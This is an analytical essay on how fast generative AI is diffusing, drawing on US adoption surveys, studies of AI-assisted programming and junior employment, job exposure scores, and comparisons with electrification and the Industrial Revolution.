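An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, with newer technologies arriving sooner after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* puts the average at 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries and also finds that lags have shortened. Both averages include many poor countries and many old technologies, so they are a bad forecast of the lag for a new technology in the country that invented it.

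The economists infer the date of arrival from the way use grows afterwards. According to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), the growth curves of a given technology look alike in different countries apart from two shifts. In simplified form,

y = a + f(t − D)

where y is how much a country uses the technology, t is the time since its invention and f is the curve that all countries share. D is the adoption lag, which moves the curve sideways, and a is the intensity of use, which moves it up or down. The two can differ a great deal. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* finds that developing economies use technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones.

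Generative AI has a very short adoption lag. In most countries, anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Measuring from the first large language models, around 2018, adds only a few years. By this measure, AI has clearly arrived faster than earlier technologies. But the lag (D) does not measure intensity of use (a), since a country can have a technology for decades and make little use of it.

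In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve when the measure includes how much people use them as well as how many people do. They also found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4 per cent a year, a rate that would halve them in 17 years. The differences shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

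### Generative AI and the personal computer

The best evidence on American users comes from the Real-Time Population Survey. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes the August 2024 round as the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use at work and elsewhere. The three economists have repeated it every quarter.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes an online survey that about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 answer in each round. They come from a commercial panel of some 15 million people, who are not a random sample of the population. The economists therefore select respondents to match the country in age, sex, education, income and other characteristics, and weight the answers to correct for any remaining differences. They also copy many questions from the government's main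 employment survey to compare the results. The two surveys agree closely on earnings, hours and length of employment, which the economists did not use when selecting respondents.

The survey drew on online panels, whose members might still be unusually keen on new software. But its figure for ChatGPT use agrees with one from another survey, which recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access.

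In August 2024 the economists found that about 40 per cent of adults used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached about 20 per cent three years after their first mass-market product, and the internet also spread more slowly than generative AI. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, now puts the share at 44.6 per cent for that quarter and 61.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. The latest quarterly rise, of 3.9 percentage points, was as large as any in the series, so growth shows no sign of levelling off.

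The early growth must have been faster still. A logistic curve through the first and last of these figures, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, would put use at about 29 per cent on the day ChatGPT came out, but actual use was then close to zero. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* about a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months. They think the chart mostly shows curious people trying something they had heard a lot about, and add that the number of users had apparently only doubled a year later.

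Growth picked up again, and OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The 100 million figure was an outside estimate of monthly users, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The chart also compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends have joined, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first.

The comparison with the personal computer has a similar weakness. A computer was expensive, whereas anyone who already owned one could try ChatGPT for free. The faster uptake of generative AI therefore mainly shows that it cost less to try. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people who paid for a computer may also have used it for more hours, in which case generative AI might even have spread more slowly. This is possible, but they give no figures for hours of computer use in the 1980s.

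### From users to hours of work

The survey counts people as users if they answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" or to a similar question about use outside work. Neither question specifies a time period, so someone who uses a chatbot twice a year can truthfully answer yes. Estimates of use are much lower when the questions are stricter.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports three stricter measures from the same survey. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports results from a Gallup poll that asked 23,717 employees about AI of any kind.

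| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults 18–64 who use generative AI for anything | Spring 2026 | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work (Gallup) | February 2026 | 50% |
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work last week | Spring 2026 | 39% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week (Gallup) | February 2026 | 28% |
| Employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup) | February 2026 | 13% |
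| Work hours in which generative AI assisted | Spring 2026 | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | Spring 2026 | 2.2% |

The last two rows are rough. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains that workers choose from ranges such as one to four hours a day. A worker who chose that range and used AI on all five working days had between 5 and 20 assisted hours, and the series uses the midpoint, 12.5.

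All these measures are rising. In Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), the share for 2024 is a third. The true increase was probably larger, because the 2024 question asked whether people had ever used a chatbot and so included those who had tried one and stopped. Use at work grew less steadily. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), it was 33 per cent of employed adults in both the third quarter of 2024 and half a year later, before it began to rise.

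The share of employed adults who used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 per cent in spring 2026, an increase of 39 per cent. The share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose over roughly the same period from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, an increase of 54 per cent. Most of this growth came from additional users, since the average user's assisted time grew by only about a tenth.

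Workers also didn't report saving more time per assisted hour. Hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent of the total, but the saving per assisted hour went from about 23 minutes at first to 21 minutes in spring 2026. Yet over the same period, the length of task that the best systems could complete grew many times over.

There are more mundane explanations. Newcomers may save less time than enthusiasts, and many people don't use the strongest systems. The survey also can't distinguish between large savings. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, workers say how many more hours they would have needed without AI, and the highest answer is "more than 4", so someone who saved twenty hours in a week gives the same answer as someone who saved five.

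### Widespread but shallow use

Since August 2025 the survey has also asked what people use generative AI for. Each worker sees the ten most important tasks of their occupation, taken from a government database, and marks which they do and which they regularly do with AI. Bick and colleagues conclude that use is "widespread but shallow". More than 20 per cent of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 per cent do in only one out of six. The rate of AI use does not exceed 70 per cent for any single task.

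People who do very similar work differ a lot in whether they use AI, which suggests that capability is not the only limit on its use. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with several published scores that predict how much AI could affect each occupation. Individual scores explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of data privacy rules or because they were less comfortable with new software. Workers with more freedom to organise their own work tended to use it more.

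Experience may explain some of the remaining differences. People who have used generative AI for longer use it for more tasks, and people whose jobs include a task that AI commonly assists are more likely to use it for their other tasks. A liking for new technology could explain both patterns, but Bick and colleagues also found that outside influences on use at work predicted use at home, which suggests that people learn in one setting and carry the habit into another. If so, use within each occupation should keep growing even if the systems stop improving.

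### Firms, users and revenue

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses on whether they use AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18 per cent did at the end of 2025. The Bureau had changed its question late that year. The old question covered AI used in producing goods or services, while the new one covers AI used in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so comparing answers from before and after the change would show a jump in adoption that did not happen.

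Even on the old question, the share rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, a rate that would double it in about 16 months. However, it started from a low level, where percentage growth is usually fastest.

In November 2025 about 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, more than twice the share of firms using AI at the end of that year. Both figures can be right because the Census share gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a company with 30,000. Suppose a town has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 200 each. If only the ten large firms adopt AI, 10 per cent of firms use it, but they employ 82 per cent of the workers. Employees also use chatbots that their managers never bought and may not know about. The share of firms is therefore a poor measure of how many people work with AI, though it may be a better guide to how many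 businesses have chosen to use it.

Large firms have moved further, but with little visible effect on their profits. The consultancy McKinsey reported in August 2026 that more of them were scaling AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, while the share of companies reporting any effect on profit had stayed flat. This could mean that firms are still reorganising or that agents don't increase profits. The share is also a weak measure because it doesn't change when a company's small gain becomes a large one.

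People who think AI is spreading very fast often cite the revenue of AI companies, which has grown at a rate with few precedents, according to the companies themselves and press reports. Revenue includes uses of AI that surveys of workers miss. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails overnight uses a lot of computing, but no employee would report it as an hour of assisted work. However, customers' spending reflects what they hope to gain from AI more directly than what they do gain. Many published figures are also one good month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

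The companies' records of conversations are also hard to use. In OpenAI's data, more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing documents, although the government database lists that task only for occupations that employ 2.4 per cent of workers. Bick and colleagues point out that a lawyer who asks for help with a paragraph is preparing a legal document, but a program that sorts conversations usually can't tell that the user is a lawyer. The records also contain nothing about people who don't use AI.

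### The effect on national productivity

The survey allows a rough estimate of how much AI could have added to American productivity. If workers turned every saved hour into more output, saving 2.2 per cent of work hours would raise output per hour by about 2.2 per cent. That is about 0.6 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, close to the 0.68 points that Crafts attributes to information and communications technology in 1974–90. Since late 2024 the estimated gain has been slower, at 0.3 to 0.4 points a year.

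The true figure is probably lower. Workers may misjudge how much time they save, and they may spend some of it on longer breaks or on checking work nobody needed. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the survey team's first estimate, for August 2024, which was only 0.125 to 0.875 per cent in total. That estimate was based on a finding that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of work hours, and it in effect treated each of those hours as a quarter more productive. On the other hand, the survey leaves out agents that work unattended, and it can't record very large time savings.

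National statistics can't yet show whether generative AI has raised productivity growth. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), Thompson observed that GDP growth was average and unemployment still below 5 per cent. Those figures rule out explosive growth, but not a gain of half a percentage point a year, because productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons. The productivity J-curve suggests that time spent reorganising could also hide part of an early gain.

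### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this gap between what AI can do and what it does for the economy to close only over decades. They consider AI important enough to compare with electricity, but call it "normal" because they think it will change society through the same slow process as earlier general-purpose technologies. They divide that process into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

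| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Tests of capability | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation in products | A code editor with AI | Trials with professionals | Systems that can do a task don't yet do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys of users | People need time to learn, and caution where mistakes are dangerous |
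| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs change slowly |

One of their examples of an unreliable product is a program that the medical software company Epic sold to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already recognised the sepsis. Self-driving cars show how long it can take to make a product reliable. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but cars have to gather experience on real roads, where safety limits how fast the trials can expand, and this took more than two decades.

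Adoption figures can be high even when people use AI cautiously. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

The stages explain why Narayanan and Kapoor are not worried by rapid progress in the laboratory. Suppose invention takes 2 years, products 3, early adoption 5 and adaptation 20, one after the other. If invention became instantaneous, the total would fall only from 30 years to 28. Real stages overlap, and experience with products leads to new inventions, but a critic who expects the effects of AI to arrive much sooner still has to show that something will shorten adaptation.

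### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that AI reaches its users over networks that already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that putting a system in front of hundreds of millions of people doesn't make them use it well. They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but think it mainly makes diffusion feel faster, because people now have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house before they could afford it at home. Survey evidence on hours of use supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but "slightly" seems to understate the effect on early adoption, since more than 60 per cent of American adults under 65 took up generative AI within three and a half years.

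AI might also help people adopt it. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports this objection more than their case. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically applies more reasoning when a question needs it, and use rose dramatically. The change removed a delay caused by habit, but it worked because users didn't have to do anything. A company that wants AI to approve loans has to decide who is responsible for a bad one, and an automatic switch can't settle that. OpenAI also sends engineers to customers such as John Deere, which makes farm machinery, to fit AI into their work, which suggests that AI can't yet do that job alone.

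A third objection is that new firms have no old software or job descriptions to reorganise, just as the Keating Wheel Company's new factory had no line shaft. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the worst bottlenecks lie outside the firm. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost, and a new airline has to use it too. In law, if both sides can produce twice as many arguments, clients may pay as much as before and wait as long for a judgment.

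This reply is convincing for airports, courts and medicine, but much less so for advertising, software or online retail, where newcomers need little permission and customers can switch quickly. The Census figures count how many firms use AI, so they can't show how much business newcomers are winning.

The most far-reaching objection is that AI might improve itself, with systems building better systems and each generation arriving faster than the last. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives self-improvement a 60 per cent chance by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving a system's design can't remove obstacles outside it. A drug, for example, still needs trials on people, and societies limit how quickly anyone may run them. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improvement would make this more likely. The admission matters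 because an AI system good enough to run most of a company would make the third objection much stronger, and existing firms would then have to adapt quickly or lose their customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not shorten their forecast in 2026. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the changes to take decades, not months or years. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists essays for that year that mostly extend the argument to particular fields, including legal services and AI research. That November, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

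Three and a half years of data can't confirm a forecast about decades, but the share of work hours assisted by AI may be the most useful series to watch. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent and keeps its growth rate since late 2024, AI will assist half of all American work hours in about 2036. Electric motors took roughly two decades to go from under 5 per cent of factory power to half, so AI would have made the same rise in about half the time. The estimate rests on two survey results, and a lower ceiling would delay the date or mean that AI never reaches half. Even if AI does assist half of all work hours, firms may not have reorganised, just as a high share of electric power didn't mean that factories had reorganised.

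## Programmers and other office workers since 2023

Generative AI assists only about 6 per cent of American working hours, but in programming it already does much of the work. Programming since 2023 is therefore the best early evidence of what happens to an office job once AI can do much of it. So far, the amount of finished software has risen much less than the amount of code. Employment of young people in jobs AI can do has fallen, though economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

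### How much code AI writes

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 that the share was well over 30 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's new code at over 80 per cent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell AI and decide for themselves what counts as AI-generated code, and outsiders can't check the figures.

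The share of code attributed to AI depends heavily on the definition. In June 2024 Google's engineers reported that AI had supplied half of the characters in new code, not counting pasted text. Pichai's figure four months later was about half as high. Neither figure measures saved labour. If a programmer types the first half of a line and the software completes it, AI has written half the line, even though the programmer made all the decisions.

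Researchers outside these companies have also estimated how much programmers use AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. By the end of 2024, AI had helped write around a third of new functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI in 17 per cent of proposed code changes at 224 organisations. This is a lower bound because AI can help with code without leaving a trace.

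### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the shared code, and merging it means accepting those changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

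The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109 per cent. Some of that growth would have happened without AI. To account for this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with co-workers who had not yet started using AI, give average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

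Output rose by only about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, and took nine months to double. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was about 44 per cent in repositories started since 2022, but only 12 per cent in older ones, where it could be due to chance. Electric motors were similarly worth most to factories in new buildings.

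Few companies will match these conditions. This company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its monthly bill for Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at each stage between a line of code and a published program. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes lines, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

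| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

The often-quoted rise of 180 per cent in coding activity refers to commits. Releases rose by only 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. How far one can replace the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), the output of a stage is

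y = (½·x^(−3) + ½·h^(−3))^(−1/3)

where x is the amount of code that arrives and h is the human work of checking and releasing it. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and so does an unlimited amount. As with Amdahl's law, the part that people still do sets the limit.

Developers choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just as a busy project begins, which would exaggerate the effect. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by matching adopters with developers who were similarly active at the time. A 30 per cent rise in releases would still be large by historical standards, similar to the gain manufacturers reported from electric driving in 1901.

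Whether customers have benefited is less clear. In four large app stores and download sites, the number of new programs rose after mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new programs in their first three months did not rise. The additional programs may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie.

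### Review and testing

Another developer normally checks a pull request for mistakes before it is merged. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by relying less on human reviewers and more on AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

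Even so, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands, would not show up in that measure.

Testing poses a similar problem. A computer can run thousands of tests in minutes, but somebody has to decide what the program should do in each case. If AI writes both the program and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

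In open-source projects, which anyone can read and contribute to, the bottleneck is harder to see. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged pull requests from AI agents faster, on average, than those from people, perhaps because agents more often get simple tasks. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of merged pull requests that a person had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Projects can merge quickly by skipping review, so fast merging doesn't show that reviewers are keeping up.

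AI has made code easier to produce, which for now makes careful reviewers more valuable, just as cheap yarn once made weavers more valuable. This may not last long, since AI already does part of the reviewing.

### The gap for young workers

Having more code to check could lead companies to hire more programmers, or to keep only those experienced enough to check it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed employment figures. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect.

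Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other three, so 19 per cent is not the share of jobs that disappeared. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

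The gap comes from firms hiring fewer newcomers. Young workers already in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Pay has hardly adjusted, whereas the handloom weavers' pay collapsed while their numbers were still growing. The gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so it isn't limited to programmers.

Comparing age groups within the same occupations rules out causes that affect everyone in an occupation equally, such as a general fall in demand for software, but not causes other than AI that mainly affect beginners. The economists tested several possible causes of this kind by comparing the most and least exposed groups among workers aged 22 to 25, this time at firms present since 2018.

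| Differences between occupations allowed for | Gap, percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | ±10 |
| Both of these and exposure to interest rates | −8.0 | ±11 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs and makes it hard to distinguish from chance. Graduates' jobs may have had a bad few years for reasons other than AI. But AI is best at work that graduates do, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. A similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree supports this second explanation. However, exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

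### Remote work as a rival explanation

The economists Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that the spread of working from home is a better explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Beginners learn much of their job from the people around them, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the work. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of new hires going to early-career workers fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

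AI and remote work appeared about equally important when each was analysed separately. A large increase (two standard deviations) in an occupation's exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that could be due to chance.

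This method can separate the two causes only through jobs that are exposed to one much more than the other. A hotel receptionist, for example, does a lot of work that AI could help with but can't do it from home. Such jobs are a minority, and they may be unusual in other ways. If the exposure score for one cause is less accurate, the method will also tend to understate that cause's effect.

The timing of the decline in junior hiring favours remote work over AI as an explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that the decline started about six months before ChatGPT came out. The same article cites an analysis by the New York Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, that also linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work rather than AI. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests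 remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports lower earnings among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, their gap fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. However, Lambert and Schindler measure hiring, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll data to count everyone employed. They also start from November 2022, so their study leaves out any earlier decline.

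Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept widening, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. This is weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it seems. If firms cut junior hiring once and kept it low, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 would keep falling for about four years, until the whole age group had been replaced. Their better argument is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it for help. Remote work does not obviously explain that difference.

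The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate, standardised tasks, which AI could then take over. Remote work would then explain why the decline began before ChatGPT, and AI would explain why it has lasted.

### No spike in graduate unemployment

The economists Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to other people, according to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026). Such a rise would be expected if AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years for young people both with and without degrees. It takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause, since people without degrees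 are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

Comparing graduates with other workers removes the effect of a generally weak economy better than the payroll gap alone does. But an unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. It leaves out graduates who wanted to be programmers and now work in shops, and people who stay at university longer.

Employment in jobs exposed to AI can fall without a spike in unemployment. In the payroll data, the two most exposed groups of jobs accounted for about 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25, and their decline removed about 6 per cent of the age group's jobs. Growth in other jobs made up for most of that loss, so total employment in the age group fell by only 2 per cent. Young women similarly found other work after towns automated their telephone switchboards.

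Rost and Stephany took a more direct approach and asked managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. They randomly assigned each manager a description of beginners' work that was either standardised, such as maintaining data, or required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a scale of 1 to 5, managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower for the work that required judgement. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, this difference must come from the task rather than the kind of firm or the state of the economy. However, the survey measured what managers say they would do, not whom they hire. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers, though by less than their hiring of beginners.

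### How researchers score jobs for exposure

The claim that AI replaces intellectual rather than physical work rests largely on exposure scores. The most widely used come from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They took the tasks that a government database lists for each occupation and asked both people and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the model can do this alone, ½ if it would need extra software and 0 if it can't. In its simplest form, an occupation's score is

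exposure = (E₁ + ½·E₂) / N

where E₁ and E₂ are the numbers of tasks in the first two categories and N is the total. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which 8 score 1 and 6 score ½, has an exposure of 0.55.

Translators, writers and proofreaders score near the top, while dishwashers, cement masons and motorcycle mechanics score at or near zero. The scores do not predict job losses, because halving the time a task takes can also increase demand for it. Another approach, Anthropic's Economic Index, counts the tasks people actually use Claude for. This avoids guessing but leaves out users of other systems and tasks that people have yet to try.

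Industrial robots affected almost the opposite group. In 2020 the economist Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with job descriptions and found that robots mostly threatened men with little schooling, whereas AI was aimed at better-educated workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4 per cent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, with manual workers in manufacturing losing most.

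The contrast between muscle and thinking therefore describes today's AI fairly well, but "intellectual" is too broad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. The German managers made a similar distinction within beginners' work. A junior analyst who produces standard reports may be more at risk than a senior one in the same office, although both do only intellectual work.

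### Whether physical work is protected

Robots work best in places that people have arranged to suit them. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had a million robots, mostly moving goods around its warehouses, but it still employed about 1.5 million people.

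Less orderly places are harder to automate. Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in driverless taxis by spring 2025, after well over a decade of development. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot. 1X planned to have an employee steer it remotely for chores it had not yet learned. If such a robot lasted three years and worked 2,000 hours a year, its purchase price would come to about $3.30 an hour, so price is a smaller obstacle than reliability.

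The methods behind language models could remove part of that obstacle, because robots can also learn from examples. Collecting the examples takes longer, since a robot has to move real objects or practise in a realistic enough simulation. Mistakes are also more expensive than in programming, where a failed test costs almost nothing. These difficulties could delay the automation of physical work for years, but none of them permanently limits what robots can do.

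Even capable robots would spread more slowly than chatbots, because manufacturers have to build each one. If they made a million general-purpose robots in the first year and doubled yearly production every two years, they would have built about 75 million after ten years, in a world with more than three billion workers. So manual workers would have more warning than office workers.

Some workers would get a shorter warning than others. Taxi and lorry drivers, whose work is mostly a single task, may be replaced well before plumbers are, much as horses disappeared faster from city streets than from farms.

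## The Industrial Revolution as a change in the rate of economic growth

In the most ambitious comparison, AI could be a second Industrial Revolution that would change how fast the whole economy grows. For most of history, average income barely rose from one century to the next, but since the nineteenth century it has doubled every few decades in the leading economies. If AI brought a change of similar size, output could double every few years or faster. People who expect this base their view on the long-run record of growth and the idea that AI can do research.

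### How slow the original was

*Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews research on British growth and concludes that growth accelerated gradually, without a "take-off". Economists once believed that it rose sharply in the late eighteenth century. In 1982 the economic historian C. Knick Harley published a new index of industrial production, which put growth between 1760 and 1830 about a third lower than earlier estimates. Later work by Crafts and by Stephen Broadberry also found a slow start.

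Labour productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1830, and its growth rate reached about 0.8 per cent only in 1860, according to estimates by Crafts reported by ITIF (2020). Even at 0.4 per cent a year, productivity would have risen by only 27 per cent over those sixty years. Income per head grew by about 0.48 per cent a year from 1700 to 1870, a rate that doubles it in 145 years. Economics Observatory uses the term "take-off" but dates it from about 1820, well after the first factories.

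The acceleration also began before the factories. Broadberry and his co-authors reconstructed English output back to 1270 and found no trend growth in income per head before the 1660s, then one acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and another after it.

The British record contains no example of growth jumping within a few years. Unremarkable GDP growth in the first years of AI therefore can't rule out a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. But anyone who expects AI to make growth jump that quickly needs an argument that doesn't rest on the British precedent.

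Economists also disagree about whether the growth that followed the Industrial Revolution was steadily exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. A gain of 2 points a year is 2 per cent growth when productivity is at 100, but only 1 per cent when it is at 200. Philippon estimates that the yearly gain increased only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same pattern across countries and periods. On this account, percentage growth normally slows, and only a rare change in the economy speeds it up again.

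### Hanson's growth modes

Over a much longer period, economic history may consist of a few growth modes. In each mode, output doubles at a constant interval until a far faster mode takes over. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The table gives rounded figures from his later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

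| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

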